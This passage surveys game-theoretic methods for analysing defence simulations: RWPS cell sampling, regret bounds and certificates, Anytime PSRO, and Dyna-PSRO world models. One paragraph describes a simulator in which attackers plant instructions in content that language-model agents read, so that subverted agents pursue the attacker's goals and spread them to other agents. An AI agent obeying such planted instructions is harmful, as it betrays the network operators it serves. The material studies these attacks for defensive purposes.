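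Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also found many cycles in the recorded preferences. Sorting assumes there are none, because it infers most results from others. If merge sort compared the champion and the specialist from the ladder example first, it would put the specialist ahead. Later comparisons would place the specialist behind the other 18 agents, and the champion, already ranked below the specialist, would finish last. The guarantee would still hold, because it ensures only the order that the same algorithm would produce if every comparison were answered correctly.

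## Cyber-defence games: simulating only the payoffs that affect the equilibrium

In the ladder example, one missing match overturned the ranking, but a two-player equilibrium often depends on fewer cells. Once we know which strategies the equilibrium uses, we can change many of the other payoffs arbitrarily without giving either player a reason to deviate. Lanier and colleagues use this fact in Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling (RWPS), a method for network-defence games that simulates the cells most likely to affect the equilibrium and predicts the rest.

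Network defence needs a game model because a defender that does well against one attacker may do badly against another. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, tested a published defender in CAGE Challenge 4, a widely used cyber-defence benchmark. The defender averaged −187 against the benchmark's standard attacker and −1,116 against an attacker they designed to do more damage.

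*CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) presents a simulator for this kind of analysis. It models a network of devices with particular operating systems and software. At each step, the attacker can probe other devices or launch an exploit from a US government database of vulnerabilities. The defender can scan for unusual activity, restore devices from a saved state, upgrade software or block connections. The attacker knows which devices it controls, but the defender sees only anomaly scores. The game isn't zero-sum, because the defender also gains value when devices complete work. For example, restoring a device deletes recent work, which hurts the defender without helping the attacker. In a case study modelled on Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against US infrastructure, the equilibrium defender scanned less when the network's work was worth more, because defensive actions interrupt that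 work.

The strategies in these games are policies that PSRO trains. *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (Palmer, Swaby and colleagues, 2025) describes this training as computationally demanding for cyber agents and proposes a way to speed it up. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) restricts each decision to a few devices that a learned model identifies as relevant, and tests this on networks of up to 20,000 devices. RWPS leaves the training unchanged and reduces only the simulation needed for the payoff table.

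### How RWPS chooses cells

In each PSRO round, RWPS has a budget of new cells to simulate and proceeds as follows:

1. Describe every policy by a list of numbers, called an embedding, without running the simulator.
2. Train three small neural networks to predict both players' payoffs from a pair of embeddings, using every payoff simulated since the PSRO run began.
3. Draw 32 plausible versions of the game, solve each one, and average each player's mixed strategies.
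4. Score every unsimulated cell by how much these average strategies use it, multiplied by how much the three networks disagree about it.
5. Simulate the cell with the highest score or, with probability 15%, a random cell. Repeat until a third of the budget is spent, then go back to step 2.
6. When the whole budget is spent, retrain the networks, fill the remaining cells with their predictions and solve the table.

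For a neural controller, the embedding can be a behavioural fingerprint, the average and spread of the controller's outputs on 32 fixed network states. A simpler choice is an identity tag, a list with a 1 in the policy's own position and 0 everywhere else. With identity tags, the networks can learn that a policy tends to do well or badly, but the tags contain no information about which policies are similar.

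Each network trains on a different random resample of the simulated payoffs, so disagreement between them is a rough measure of uncertainty. Until it has eight payoffs to train on, RWPS instead uses a simple row-and-column model, which predicts the payoff in a cell from how well that cell's two policies have done elsewhere in the table.

Each of the 32 versions in step 3 leaves out a fifth of the policies and replaces the unknown payoffs with random draws around the predictions. This takes computing time but no simulation. If $\bar p_i$ is the average probability of defender policy $i$, and $\hat\sigma_{ij}$ is the disagreement about cell $(i,j)$, the score is

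$$\tilde p_i\,\tilde q_j\,\hat\sigma_{ij},\qquad \tilde p_i=0.75\,\bar p_i+\frac{0.25}{n_D},$$

where $n_D$ is the number of defender policies, and $\tilde q_j$ is the same quantity for the attacker.

Averaging each player's strategies before multiplying them matters when the 32 solutions disagree. Suppose half the solutions pair defender policy 1 with attacker policy 1, and the other half pair policy 2 with policy 2. Averaging the products would give weight only to those two pairings. Multiplying the averages gives all four pairings a weight of 0.25, including the two cross pairings, whose simulated payoffs could show which solution is right.

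The formula also gives some weight to policies that no solution plays. With ten policies per player, a policy with an average probability of 0.5 has a smoothed weight of 0.4, and an unplayed policy has 0.025. The product is 0.16 for a cell where two policies with weight 0.4 meet and 0.01 where one of them meets an unplayed policy, so the second cell needs 16 times as much disagreement to get the same score. But cells like the second show whether a player could gain by switching to an unplayed policy. Lanier and colleagues acknowledge that their rule simulates too few of these cells and relies partly on the random draws to cover them.

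### Policies that look alike

A fingerprint based on 32 network states can't describe what a policy does in other states. Suppose two attackers behave identically except that one of them knows how to take over a domain controller, the machine that manages a network's logins. If no attacker can reach a domain controller in any of the 32 states, the two have the same embedding. Once RWPS has simulated the weaker attacker thoroughly, the neural networks will predict that the other is equally weak, and their predictions will be similar, so its cells get low scores.

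Lanier and colleagues prove that a deterministic rule can miss such a policy completely if it uses only the embeddings and the payoffs simulated so far. They run the rule on a game in which both policies are weak, find an attacker policy for which it simulated no payoffs, and replace that policy with the dangerous one. The embeddings and the simulated payoffs stay the same, so the rule makes the same choices and misses the dangerous policy.

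Their theorem is stated too broadly, for every budget smaller than the full table. The proof needs a column in which the rule simulates no cells, and a rule that starts with one cell in every column leaves no such column. So the argument works only when the budget has fewer cells than there are attacker policies. This held within a single late round of the experiments, where RWPS could simulate ten cells of a 14 by 14 table. At that budget, the chance that its random draws include a given column in a round is about 10% to 14%.

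Simulating one cell of the dangerous column also doesn't correct the predictions for the others. The networks still receive identical inputs for the two attackers, so they would predict a value between the two payoffs for every cell of either column that RWPS hasn't simulated.

### Weighting errors by the opponent's play

Let $D_{ij}$ be the defender's true payoff when defender policy $i$ meets attacker policy $j$, let $\hat D_{ij}$ be the estimate, and let $E_{ij}=\hat D_{ij}-D_{ij}$ be the error. Suppose the defender's mixture $p$ and the attacker's mixture $q$ are an equilibrium of the estimated game. If the defender switches to policy $i$, its true payoff is

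$$\sum_j q_jD_{ij}=\sum_j q_j\hat D_{ij}-\sum_j q_jE_{ij}.$$

No policy does better than $p$ in the estimated game, so the first sum on the right is at most $\sum_{k,j}p_kq_j\hat D_{kj}$. That is the defender's true equilibrium payoff plus $\sum_{k,j}p_kq_jE_{kj}$. Subtracting the true equilibrium payoff from both sides gives

$$\text{defender's regret}\;\le\;\max_i\Big(-\sum_j q_jE_{ij}\Big)+\sum_{k,j}p_kq_jE_{kj}.$$

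The first term is large if the table understates what the defender could earn by deviating, and the second is large if the table overstates what the defender earns at the equilibrium. Only these two kinds of error can hide an incentive to deviate. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, as in the two-bidder auction, the two terms cancel.

If we ignore the signs, both terms are at most the largest weighted error in any row, so

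$$\text{defender's regret}\;\le\;2\max_i\sum_j q_j\,|E_{ij}|.$$

Each payoff error is now weighted by the probability that the attacker plays that column. Suppose the attacker plays its first policy with probability 0.7, its second with probability 0.3, and never plays its third. If the defender's payoffs are off by at most 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60 in the three columns, the weighted error is at most 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.065, and the defender's regret is at most twice that, or 0.13. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) proves an older bound of twice the largest error in any column, which here is 1.2, more than the whole payoff range.

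The same argument bounds the attacker's regret, using errors in the attacker's payoffs weighted by $p$. Those errors do matter in the third column, because the attacker might gain by switching to its third policy.

Lanier and colleagues checked the bounds on 240 runs with 21 by 21 tables. The first bound, which keeps the signs, was typically 2.3 times the actual regret, compared with 11.4 times for the older bound. It held in every run only after they added the small regret that their equilibrium solver left in the estimated game. They conclude that their tighter bounds need no access to the true payoffs, but the bounds contain the errors $E_{ij}$, which an analyst can't compute without those payoffs. The bounds explain why the method works, but an analyst with a real simulator needs a different guarantee.

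### How many cells make prediction errors harmless

Only the columns that the attacker plays affect the defender's regret. If the attacker's equilibrium mixture has $s_A$ policies in its support, those columns contain $n_Ds_A$ cells. The attacker's regret depends on the rows that the defender plays, which contain $n_As_D$ cells. The $s_Ds_A$ cells where both players' supports meet are in both groups, so the number of different cells is

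$$n_Ds_A+n_As_D-s_Ds_A.$$

If the analyst has simulated all of these, no prediction error in the other cells can increase either player's regret. This is the size of a confirmation run for a mixed profile. With one policy in each support and 21 policies per player, it gives the 41 cells from the section on choosing what to simulate. For larger supports in the same 441-cell table:

| Policies in each support | Calculation | Cells | Share of the table |
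|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 × 2 + 21 × 2 − 2 × 2 | 80 | 18% |
| 12 | 21 × 12 + 21 × 12 − 12 × 12 | 360 | 82% |

The saving therefore depends mostly on how many policies the equilibrium uses, and it grows with the size of the payoff table. With 100 policies per player, an equilibrium that uses 2 policies per player requires simulating 396 of the 10,000 cells, and one that uses 12 requires 2,256.

If a few of the necessary cells are still predictions, they add at most $2\beta w$ to the regret bound, where $\beta$ is the maximum prediction error and $w$ is the maximum share of the opponent's probability that falls on predicted cells in any relevant row or column. For example, with $\beta = 0.3$ and $w = 0.1$, they add at most 0.06.

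Prediction errors can still affect which equilibrium the solver finds, and a different one may exist among the cells that nobody simulated. This is less of a concern in zero-sum games. Maiti, Boczar and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Algorithm to Find all Nash Equilibria*, note that if neither a cell's row nor its column appears in any equilibrium, changing its payoff leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. Their algorithm finds the complete set with a number of exact queries that grows roughly as $nk^5$, where $n$ is the number of strategies per player and $k$ is the number that appear in some equilibrium. With $n=21$ and $k=2$, $nk^5$ is 672, more than the 441 cells in the table, so the algorithm is useful only for much larger games.

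An analyst doesn't know the supports in advance. Lanier and colleagues suggest estimating them from the 32 solved versions of the game. If the formula then gives nearly the whole table, the analyst might as well simulate everything. Otherwise, they describe a procedure that corrects its own guesses:

1. Solve the table, including the predicted cells.
2. Simulate every missing cell in the columns that the attacker plays and the rows that the defender plays.
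3. Retrain the networks and solve again.
4. If the new equilibrium uses a row or column with missing cells, go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

Every round completes at least one more row or column, so with 21 policies per player the procedure stops after at most 42 rounds. In the worst case it simulates the whole table. It needs few new simulations late in a PSRO run, when new policies no longer change the equilibrium. If each pool grows from 20 to 21 policies and both supports still contain two policies, it simulates four new cells, while completing the table would take 41.

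### A certificate from simulated payoffs

The analyst can also compute an upper bound on regret, called a certificate, from the simulated payoffs alone. In the defender's table, it replaces every unsimulated payoff with the highest possible one. This may exaggerate what the defender could earn by deviating, but it can't understate it. If the analyst has simulated all the cells where the two supports meet, then

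$$\text{defender's regret}\;\le\;\max_i\sum_jq_jD^{\max}_{ij}-\sum_{k,j}p_kq_j\hat D_{kj}+2\zeta,$$

where $D^{\max}$ is the table filled in this way and $\zeta$ allows for noise in the simulated cells. The attacker's certificate is similar. With at least $m$ runs per simulated cell, noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and confidence $1-\delta$,

$$\zeta=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\left(\ln(4n_Dn_A/\delta)+\ln\log_2(2m)\right)}{m}}.$$

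The term with $\log_2(2m)$ makes the certificate valid even though the method chose its cells after looking at earlier results.

If the attacker plays a column with probability 0.3 and one of its cells has not been simulated, the certificate uses a payoff of 1 for that cell. If the true payoff is 0.4, the bound for deviating to that cell's row is 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18 too high until the cell is simulated.

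Lanier and colleagues tested the certificate on three games with 21 policies per player, using four runs for each simulated cell. It held in all 48 runs but was very loose. On payoffs between 0 and 1, the average certificate was about 0.94 in two of the games and 0.52 in the third, while the average true regret was between 0.017 and 0.062. Noise accounts for 0.481 of each certificate, the value of $2\zeta$ for four runs with $\sigma=0.1$. Much of the rest arises because equilibria used policies outside the expected supports, so the certificate filled the missing cells with the maximum payoff.

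Even if the analyst has simulated all the cells that matter, a tight certificate requires many runs:

| Size of the noise term | Runs per cell | Total for 80 cells | Total for all 441 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 4 | 320 | 1,764 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 1,280 | 7,056 |
| 0.10 | 101 | 8,080 | 44,541 |
| 0.05 | 408 | 32,640 | 179,928 |

Confirming a fixed candidate separately on new data would take fewer runs, because the analyst only has to estimate 42 deviation payoffs, 21 for each player. By the same kind of calculation, estimating all of them to within 0.05, and so the regret to within 0.1, takes 30 runs for each of the 80 cells if both players mix evenly over two policies, and 60 if they play one of the two almost all the time. The total is 2,400 to 4,800 runs, compared with 8,080 for the certificate.

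The optimistic fill works for checking a solution but not for finding one. When the solver used it, every unsimulated cell had the best possible payoff, so the solution kept moving to policies with missing cells. The process had to simulate 395 to 430 of the 441 cells before it could certify anything. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) also fills rarely observed payoffs with the maximum, but for a player who learns a zero-sum game by playing it repeatedly. Over a long enough game, that player loses little by trying each unfamiliar option a limited number of times, but an analyst who can simulate only ten cells can't explore that much.

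### Results on two small games

Lanier and colleagues first tested RWPS on generated games whose true payoffs they knew. In the latent-quality game, each policy has a hidden quality, and a player's payoff is a number for the row multiplied by a number for the column, up to rescaling. The embedding consists of the hidden quality and simple functions of it, so it gives the networks exactly what determines the payoffs. In Colonel Blotto, each player distributes five soldiers over three fields, which are worth different amounts to the two players. Equilibria use two policies per player in the latent-quality game and twelve in Colonel Blotto.

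Each game has 21 policies per player. The PSRO runs started with three policies per player and ended with fourteen. Each simulated cell was run for four episodes (complete plays of the game), and the budgeted methods could simulate about 5% of the current payoff table in each round. The results table shows regret in the full game after twelve rounds, averaged over 16 repetitions.

| Method | Episodes | Regret, latent quality | Regret, Colonel Blotto |
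|---|---|---|---|
| RWPS | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 256 | 0.091 | 0.222 |
| Information-gain search | 256 | 0.113 | 0.276 |
| Random cells, one constant elsewhere | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Progressive sampling | 256 | 0.223 | 0.627 |
| Simulating every cell | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

Although its budget was only 5% per round, RWPS had simulated 64 of the 196 cells in the final table after twelve rounds, so it used about a third of the episodes of full simulation. In the latent-quality game, it had lower regret than full simulation in 13 of the 16 repetitions, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). In Colonel Blotto, full simulation was clearly better.

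A predicted payoff can be more accurate than one measured from only four noisy episodes, because the model combines evidence from the whole table. In a separate test on the latent-quality game, simulating only the 80 necessary cells gave a regret of 0.017, compared with 0.033 for simulating all 441. But that game has exactly the row-and-column structure that the simplest version of the surrogate assumes. The same test on Colonel Blotto, with 360 cells, gave a regret of 0.062, compared with 0.043 for full simulation.

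Progressive sampling did badly because its published schedule begins with 294 samples per cell, but the entire last round had a budget of 40 episodes. On fixed 21 by 21 tables, it matched RWPS only when the budget was about 100 times the number of cells.

The advantage of RWPS over minimum-regret-first search is less certain than it appears in the table. The search's regret in the latent-quality game had a standard deviation of 0.099, larger than its average, so a few bad runs probably account for much of the gap. When Lanier and colleagues reran the comparison with five repetitions, RWPS had a regret of 0.045 and the search had 0.053. When they replaced the embeddings with random numbers, the regret of RWPS rose to 0.060, while the search stayed at 0.053 because it doesn't use embeddings. They also found that the search did better on a fixed pool at low budgets. RWPS benefits from the payoffs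 of earlier rounds, and a fixed pool has none.

### Prediction or choice of cells?

Unlike random sampling, RWPS predicts the missing payoffs and uses a score to choose which cells to simulate. To separate the two effects, Lanier and colleagues also tested a version that kept the networks' predictions but chose cells at random. In the latent-quality game, regret was 0.113 with random cells and a constant in place of the missing payoffs, 0.058 with random cells and predictions, and 0.024 with full RWPS. Prediction therefore accounts for 62% of the improvement and the choice of cells for 38%. The split was the same in Colonel Blotto.

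They then kept the networks and budget fixed and changed only the acquisition rule:

| Acquisition rule | Regret, latent quality | Regret, Colonel Blotto |
|---|---|---|
| RWPS score | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Sampling near candidate equilibria | 0.032 | 0.120 |
| How often the 32 solutions use the policies | 0.035 | 0.100 |
| Avoiding opponents from the policy's training | 0.039 | 0.105 |
| Disagreement between the networks only | 0.040 | 0.116 |
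| RWPS score without smoothing | 0.048 | 0.096 |
| Random cells | 0.058 | 0.162 |

The RWPS score performed best in both games, but in the latent-quality game its lead over sampling near candidate equilibria (the rule of Sokota and colleagues) could be chance (p = 0.224). In Colonel Blotto that lead was significant, but the benefit of smoothing wasn't. Disagreement alone is a worse guide because it can lead to simulating payoffs that are very uncertain but that no equilibrium uses.

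The rule that avoids simulating a policy against the opponents it trained against assumes that training has already determined its payoffs against them. Its result was mediocre. Lanier and colleagues suggest this is because training against a mixture of opponents gives only the policy's average payoff over that mixture, which leaves the individual payoffs uncertain.

Frequently updating the predictions seems to matter in harder games. In a test on Colonel Blotto with a budget of 20% of the table, choosing one cell at a time gave a regret of 0.073, while choosing 64 at once gave 0.163. The test had only four repetitions. In the latent-quality game, the difference was within the random variation.

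### Tests on cyber-defence simulators

The first cyber test used CyGym with six policies per player. Lanier and colleagues gave every method the payoffs among the first five, which left 11 cells, all involving a newly added policy. RWPS reached its lowest regret after simulating one of them. Random sampling with a constant fill and minimum-regret-first search had to simulate most of the 11 to do as well. A version of RWPS that chose cells at random did about as well as the full method, so prediction produced most of the advantage in this test. CyGym's true payoffs are unknown, so the researchers measured regret against a table estimated from 16 runs per cell.

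The second simulator, the Agentic Network Security Game, models networks whose nodes are language-model agents. The attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, which can make the agent pursue the attacker's goals while still doing its ordinary work. A subverted agent can pass the instructions on to others. The defender can audit agents, change their prompts, reset them or isolate them. Audits are unreliable, and the attacker can't see which agents the defender has reset.

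With seven policies per player, 13 cells were missing. RWPS again reached its lowest regret after simulating one cell, but needed four without the score. Without the score, the regret was about 21,000 payoff units after one cell and 16,000 after three, compared with 197,000 using only the old payoffs. The new policies therefore mattered a great deal, and a few of their payoffs were enough to remove most of the regret.

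However, these results are weak evidence for the neural networks. Both simulators used identity tags because building fingerprints would have taken more work. A new policy's tag does not appear in the training data until the method simulates the policy's first cell, so the networks have no information about the policy before then. In the game with language-model agents, 36 known payoffs were enough to train the networks, but the networks predicted the 13 missing cells less accurately than a single average value did. Lanier and colleagues therefore used the row-and-column model throughout that test.

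RWPS had no advantage in a third simulator, Cyberwheel. The payoffs of each player's six policies differed by less than the noise. Every method that simulated any cells ended with regret of about 0.015 or less.

Noise may be a problem in other cyber simulators too. In CAGE Challenge 4, Rice and colleagues found that a defender's average score over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points from the randomness in its own choices alone. With four episodes per cell, the standard error would be about 32 points if episodes are independent, and the two leading published defenders are only about 51 points apart. Most of the difference between neighbouring cells could be noise, and an analyst would need many more runs per cell than the RWPS experiments used.

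An oddity of the simulator also accounts for 40 points of that 51-point gap. The benchmark deducts one point from a team's score each time the team orders an agent to restore a machine, even if the agent is busy and the simulator discards the order. The benchmark's published reward tables don't list this penalty. RWPS would learn it along with the other payoffs, and neither a certificate nor a confirmation run would reveal it.

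## Reusing the play that training generates

RWPS does not use the thousands of episodes that each new policy plays against the opponent's pool during training. Each episode ends with a payoff for a known pair of policies, and its steps show how the game responds to the players' actions. Anytime PSRO and its successors use these payoffs instead of simulating a payoff table separately. Dyna-PSRO uses the steps to train a model of the game in which new policies can practise.

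### Updating the mixture during training

In *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022) wanted to keep the regret of PSRO's solution from rising as the pools grow. Such a rise can happen in a zero-sum game with three strategies per player. Strategy 2 beats strategy 1 by 1 point, strategy 3 beats strategy 2 by 2 points, and all other pairings are draws. If both pools contain only strategy 1, each player could gain 1 point by switching to strategy 2, so the players' regrets add up to 2. PSRO then adds strategy 2 to both pools and solves the new table. Both players now always play strategy 2, and each could gain 2 points by switching to strategy 3, so the total regret rises to 4.

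The solution got worse because it accounts only for opponent strategies in the pool. Anytime PSRO looks for the mixture of pool strategies that loses least to an opponent who can play any strategy. Here that mixture plays strategy 1 with probability 2/3 and strategy 2 with probability 1/3. The opponent then earns 2/3 from either strategy 2 or strategy 3, and the players' regrets add up to 4/3. This total can't rise as the pools grow, because each player can keep the old mixture.

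The payoff table isn't enough to find this mixture, since the opponent's best strategy may not be in it. Anytime PSRO therefore adjusts the mixture while it trains the opponent. For each player, it does the following:

1. Start with equal probabilities on all strategies in the pool.
2. At the start of each episode, draw a strategy from the mixture and train a new opposing policy against it.
3. Record the result of the episode under the drawn strategy.
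4. At regular intervals, raise the probability of the strategies that do best against the new policy, then go back to step 2.
5. When training ends, add the new policy to the opponent's pool.

If $X_i$ is the average result of strategy $i$ over the last 1,000 episodes in which it played, step 4 changes its probability $\sigma_i$ to

$$\frac{\sigma_i\,e^{\eta X_i}}{\sum_j \sigma_j\,e^{\eta X_j}},$$

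where $\eta$ is a learning rate, 0.1 in the experiments. Suppose two strategies start at 50% each and average 0.2 and −0.4. One update moves the better one to 51.5%, and 20 updates with the same averages move it to 77%. In the three-strategy game, a mixture that relies too much on strategy 1 leads the opponent to learn strategy 2, so strategy 1 starts losing and its probability falls. If it falls too far, the opponent learns strategy 3, which beats strategy 2, and the probability rises again. Liu and colleagues print this rule without the running total, so that the probabilities depend only on the latest averages. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, no strategy could then be more than 22% likelier than another.

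With exact best responses and exact mixtures, the total regret never rises. The trained version has no such guarantee, but McAleer and colleagues found that its regret rarely rose. In a game with continuous actions, PSRO took about five million episodes to return to the regret of its random starting policies, while Anytime PSRO's regret stayed below PSRO's throughout. In Leduc poker, the two methods ended with about the same regret.

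These comparisons favour PSRO because they don't count the episodes it used to estimate payoffs. In Leduc poker, PSRO used 3,000 episodes to estimate the payoffs for each pair of policies and 100,000 to train each best response. From the 34th policy per player onwards, the uncounted episodes in each round outnumber those used to train both players' responses. Anytime PSRO doesn't need these extra episodes. Later variants keep the same idea, including *Self-Play PSRO* (2022), which adds a second new policy in each round.

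### A window of thirty strategies

Liu and colleagues point out that the estimates in Anytime PSRO get worse as the pool grows, because the same number of training episodes has to cover more opponents. With 200,000 episodes and 100 equally likely opponents, each opponent gets 2,000. (Their appendix lists a tenth as many episodes, which would leave 200.) The new policy also gets less practice against each opponent. They therefore limit the pool to 30 strategies, after which each new strategy replaces an old one.

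To choose which strategy to drop, they keep a rough payoff table built from training results. When a new policy finishes training, its average result against each policy in the window fills a new row. Because the game is zero-sum, the same numbers with opposite signs fill the new column. The method then sorts the strategies by Nash clustering:

1. Solve the rough table for an equilibrium. The strategies in its support form the top cluster.
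2. Set these aside, solve the rest of the table to get the next cluster, and repeat until every strategy is in a cluster.
3. From the last cluster, drop the strategy with the lowest equilibrium probability.

The following made-up table shows why they don't simply drop the strategy with the lowest average. Each entry is the row strategy's average result against the column strategy.

| | A | B | C | D | Average |
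|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.4 | – | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.40 |
| C | −0.6 | 0.8 | – | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| D | −0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 | – | 0.00 |

B has the lowest average, but it is the only strategy that beats A, so without it A would look unbeatable. The equilibrium mixture is 44% A, 33% B and 22% C. This leaves D alone in the last cluster, so the method drops D.

The entries in the rough table are out of date because the new policy keeps changing while it collects them. Suppose its average result against one opponent rises steadily from −0.8 to 0.4 during training. The average over all of training is −0.2, so the table records a loss to an opponent that the finished policy beats. The error stays until one of the two policies leaves the window, because the method never replays the pairing. Such errors make the newest policy look weaker than it is. Liu and colleagues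 argue that the table doesn't need to be very accurate, because it is only used to identify one fairly weak strategy.

In Leduc poker, the new method had slightly lower regret than the best competing method, a version of PSRO that rewards new policies for behaving differently from old ones. It had the lowest regret in two-player Goofspiel. PSRO took 2.58 times as long as the new method in Leduc poker, 1.81 times as long in two-player Goofspiel and 6.23 times as long in three-player Goofspiel. Measuring regret with three players would have taken too much computation, so the three-player comparison used a skill rating, which can't show whether a profile is close to an equilibrium.

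However, the regret figures don't describe the mixture that the method would give an analyst. To compare all methods fairly, Liu and colleagues computed each one's regret from an equilibrium of its final strategies, but without simulated payoffs the method can only use the rough table to find that equilibrium. An analyst could solve this by simulating a payoff table once, at the end. With 30 strategies per player, this would take 900 pairings, compared with 10,000 for a PSRO run with 100 strategies per player. A confirmation run would still be necessary.

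The best version also differed between games. In Leduc poker, Liu and colleagues combined the window with the reward for different behaviour and left out the Anytime PSRO update because it didn't help. In Goofspiel, they used the update and left out the reward. So the experiments support the window more than any particular way of choosing opponents.

The window also has to be large enough to contain the whole support of an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, PSRO with a pool limited to two strategies cycles forever, even if it drops only strategies that the current equilibrium doesn't play. If the pool contains rock and paper, the equilibrium plays only paper, so the method replaces rock with scissors. Scissors beats paper, so it then replaces paper with rock, and so on. This is a counterexample to a proof by Liu and colleagues that PSRO with a limited pool converges under this rule. The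 proof relies on the sum of the players' payoffs rising, but in a zero-sum game that sum is always zero. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a window of 30 did much better than a window of five.

### Learning how the game works

Smith and Wellman (2023), in *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models*, use the individual steps of each episode to train a world model, a neural network that predicts each player's next observation and reward from all players' current observations and actions. A player's rewards add up to its payoff. Their version of PSRO, Dyna-PSRO, uses the world model to transfer knowledge of the game from one policy to the next, so that new policies don't have to relearn the basics.

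Dyna-PSRO consists of three processes:

- Response training produces a new policy for each player against the current equilibrium, using both real play and imagined play inside the world model.
- Payoff simulation plays the missing pairings in the real game, fills in the payoff table and solves it.
- World-model training learns from the episodes that response training and payoff simulation produce, and sends updated versions of the model back to response training.

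Response training and payoff simulation alternate as in PSRO, and world-model training runs alongside them. In the first round, policies train only on real play because the world model is still untrained. Policy training then pauses while the world model trains for a million updates. Training the world model requires no additional episodes. The model also doesn't have to predict what opponents will do, because the analyst has their policies and can run them inside it.

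### Which play teaches a world model best

A world model can't be expected to predict situations missing from its training data. Smith and Wellman tested how much the variety of the data matters in Harvest, a game in which two players pick apples in an orchard. Each apple is worth 1 point, and apples grow back faster when more remain nearby, so players who pick too quickly leave less for everyone. A player can also tag a nearby rival to remove them for a while. An episode lasts 100 steps.

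They took one policy that acts at random and two that PSRO had trained, and used every possible combination of the three to generate data for seven world models. Each model got one million steps. They then tested the models on all 16 pairings of these three policies and a fourth that no model had seen. In a revised version of the paper, Smith and Wellman (2024), in *Co-Learning Empirical Games & World Models*, give the average loss, a measure of prediction error that penalises confident mistakes heavily:

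| Policies in the training data | Loss on observations | Loss on rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.63 | 3.27 |
| First PSRO policy | 5.33 | 1.55 |
| Second PSRO policy | 4.25 | 1.52 |
| Both PSRO policies | 3.76 | 1.16 |
| Random and first PSRO policy | 1.99 | 1.45 |
| Random and second PSRO policy | 1.83 | 1.78 |
| All three | 1.45 | 1.62 |

Adding the random policy cut observation loss by more than half each time. The differences in reward loss among the models trained on play from a PSRO policy are within the margin of error.

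The results differ when measured by accuracy, the share of correct predictions. The model trained on both PSRO policies had the highest accuracy on observations, 0.83, compared with 0.68 for the model trained on all three policies. Its accuracy on rewards was only 0.50, while the model trained on random play alone reached 0.73. But the random-play model predicted no reward at every step, so it would estimate every payoff in the game as zero. Its predictions were usually right because players earn nothing on most steps.

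Smith and Wellman therefore also measured recall, the share of actual rewards that a model predicts. Both models missed most of the rewards, with a recall of 0.26 for the model trained on both PSRO policies and 0.37 with the random policy added. The PSRO policies compete so hard for apples that few rewards occur in their data, while a policy facing a random opponent can pick apples undisturbed.

### Practising inside the model

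A policy can use the world model in three ways. It can practise entirely inside the model before it plays the real game, or mix imagined episodes with real ones later in training. When it plays, it can also look ahead by asking the model what would follow from each of three promising actions. Smith and Wellman trained policies against a fixed opponent in Harvest with the same amount of real play each time, and repeated most of the experiment with a poor world model:

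| Use of the model | Return, better model | Return, poor model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| Practice beforehand | 31.2 | 26.1 |
| Looking ahead | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| Looking ahead and mixed practice | 12.4 | 3.6 |
| Looking ahead and practice beforehand | 44.1 | 21.0 |
| All three | 44.3 | 33.1 |

Practice beforehand seems to matter most. Smith and Wellman suggest that it teaches a policy to judge how good predicted situations are, which the policy must do when it looks ahead. With the better model, looking ahead without that practice lowered the return by more than half. Smith and Wellman conclude that combining several kinds of planning is unlikely to do harm, but looking ahead with mixed practice alone did harm in both cases. The returns also vary a lot between runs.

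The full method, Dyna-PSRO, was then compared with PSRO on three games, with five runs of each. Only real play was counted, in units of 20 steps. In Harvest, Dyna-PSRO reached zero regret after 3.2 million units, while PSRO's lowest regret within 20 million was 5.45. In a version of Harvest where players see images, Dyna-PSRO had a regret of 0.89 after about 5 million units, compared with 6.42 for PSRO, which ended at 2.50. In a longer form of rock-paper-scissors, Dyna-PSRO had a regret of 0.002 after about 10 million units, compared with 0.0067 for PSRO, which ended at 0.0035.

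Smith and Wellman summed regret over both players and considered only deviations to policies that the two methods had found. Zero regret therefore means only that neither method had found a better reply. The saving is in real play, not computing time, because the world models are slow to run, so it suits an analyst whose simulator is the bottleneck.

### Scoring profiles inside the model

If a policy can practise in a world model, the model might also replace the simulator in estimating the payoff table. The analyst would play each pair of policies inside the model and add up the predicted rewards. Smith and Wellman tried this with the seven world models from the Harvest experiment and compared each resulting table with one from real play. The distance between the two was generally above 100, and above 1,000 for several models. They report that the game solutions computed from the predicted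 payoffs were also quite inaccurate, and that the approach is impractical for now.

They call this measure an L2 distance, which normally means the square root of the sum of squared errors. A player can pick at most one apple per step and an episode has 100 steps, so no payoff can be off by more than 100. If the table has the 16 pairings of the earlier test, with two payoffs each, the largest possible distance is 566. The reported figures are therefore probably sums of squares without the square root. If so, a distance of 100 means a typical error of about 2 apples per payoff, and 1,000 means about 6. An error of 6 could easily create or hide an incentive to deviate, because it is larger than PSRO's remaining regret of 5.45 in the same game.

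The test was not the best case for world models, because each of the seven models had seen only a million steps, while the 3.2 million units of real play in the Dyna-PSRO run amount to 64 million steps. Smith and Wellman's 2024 version repeats the negative result but describes the idea as plausible future work.

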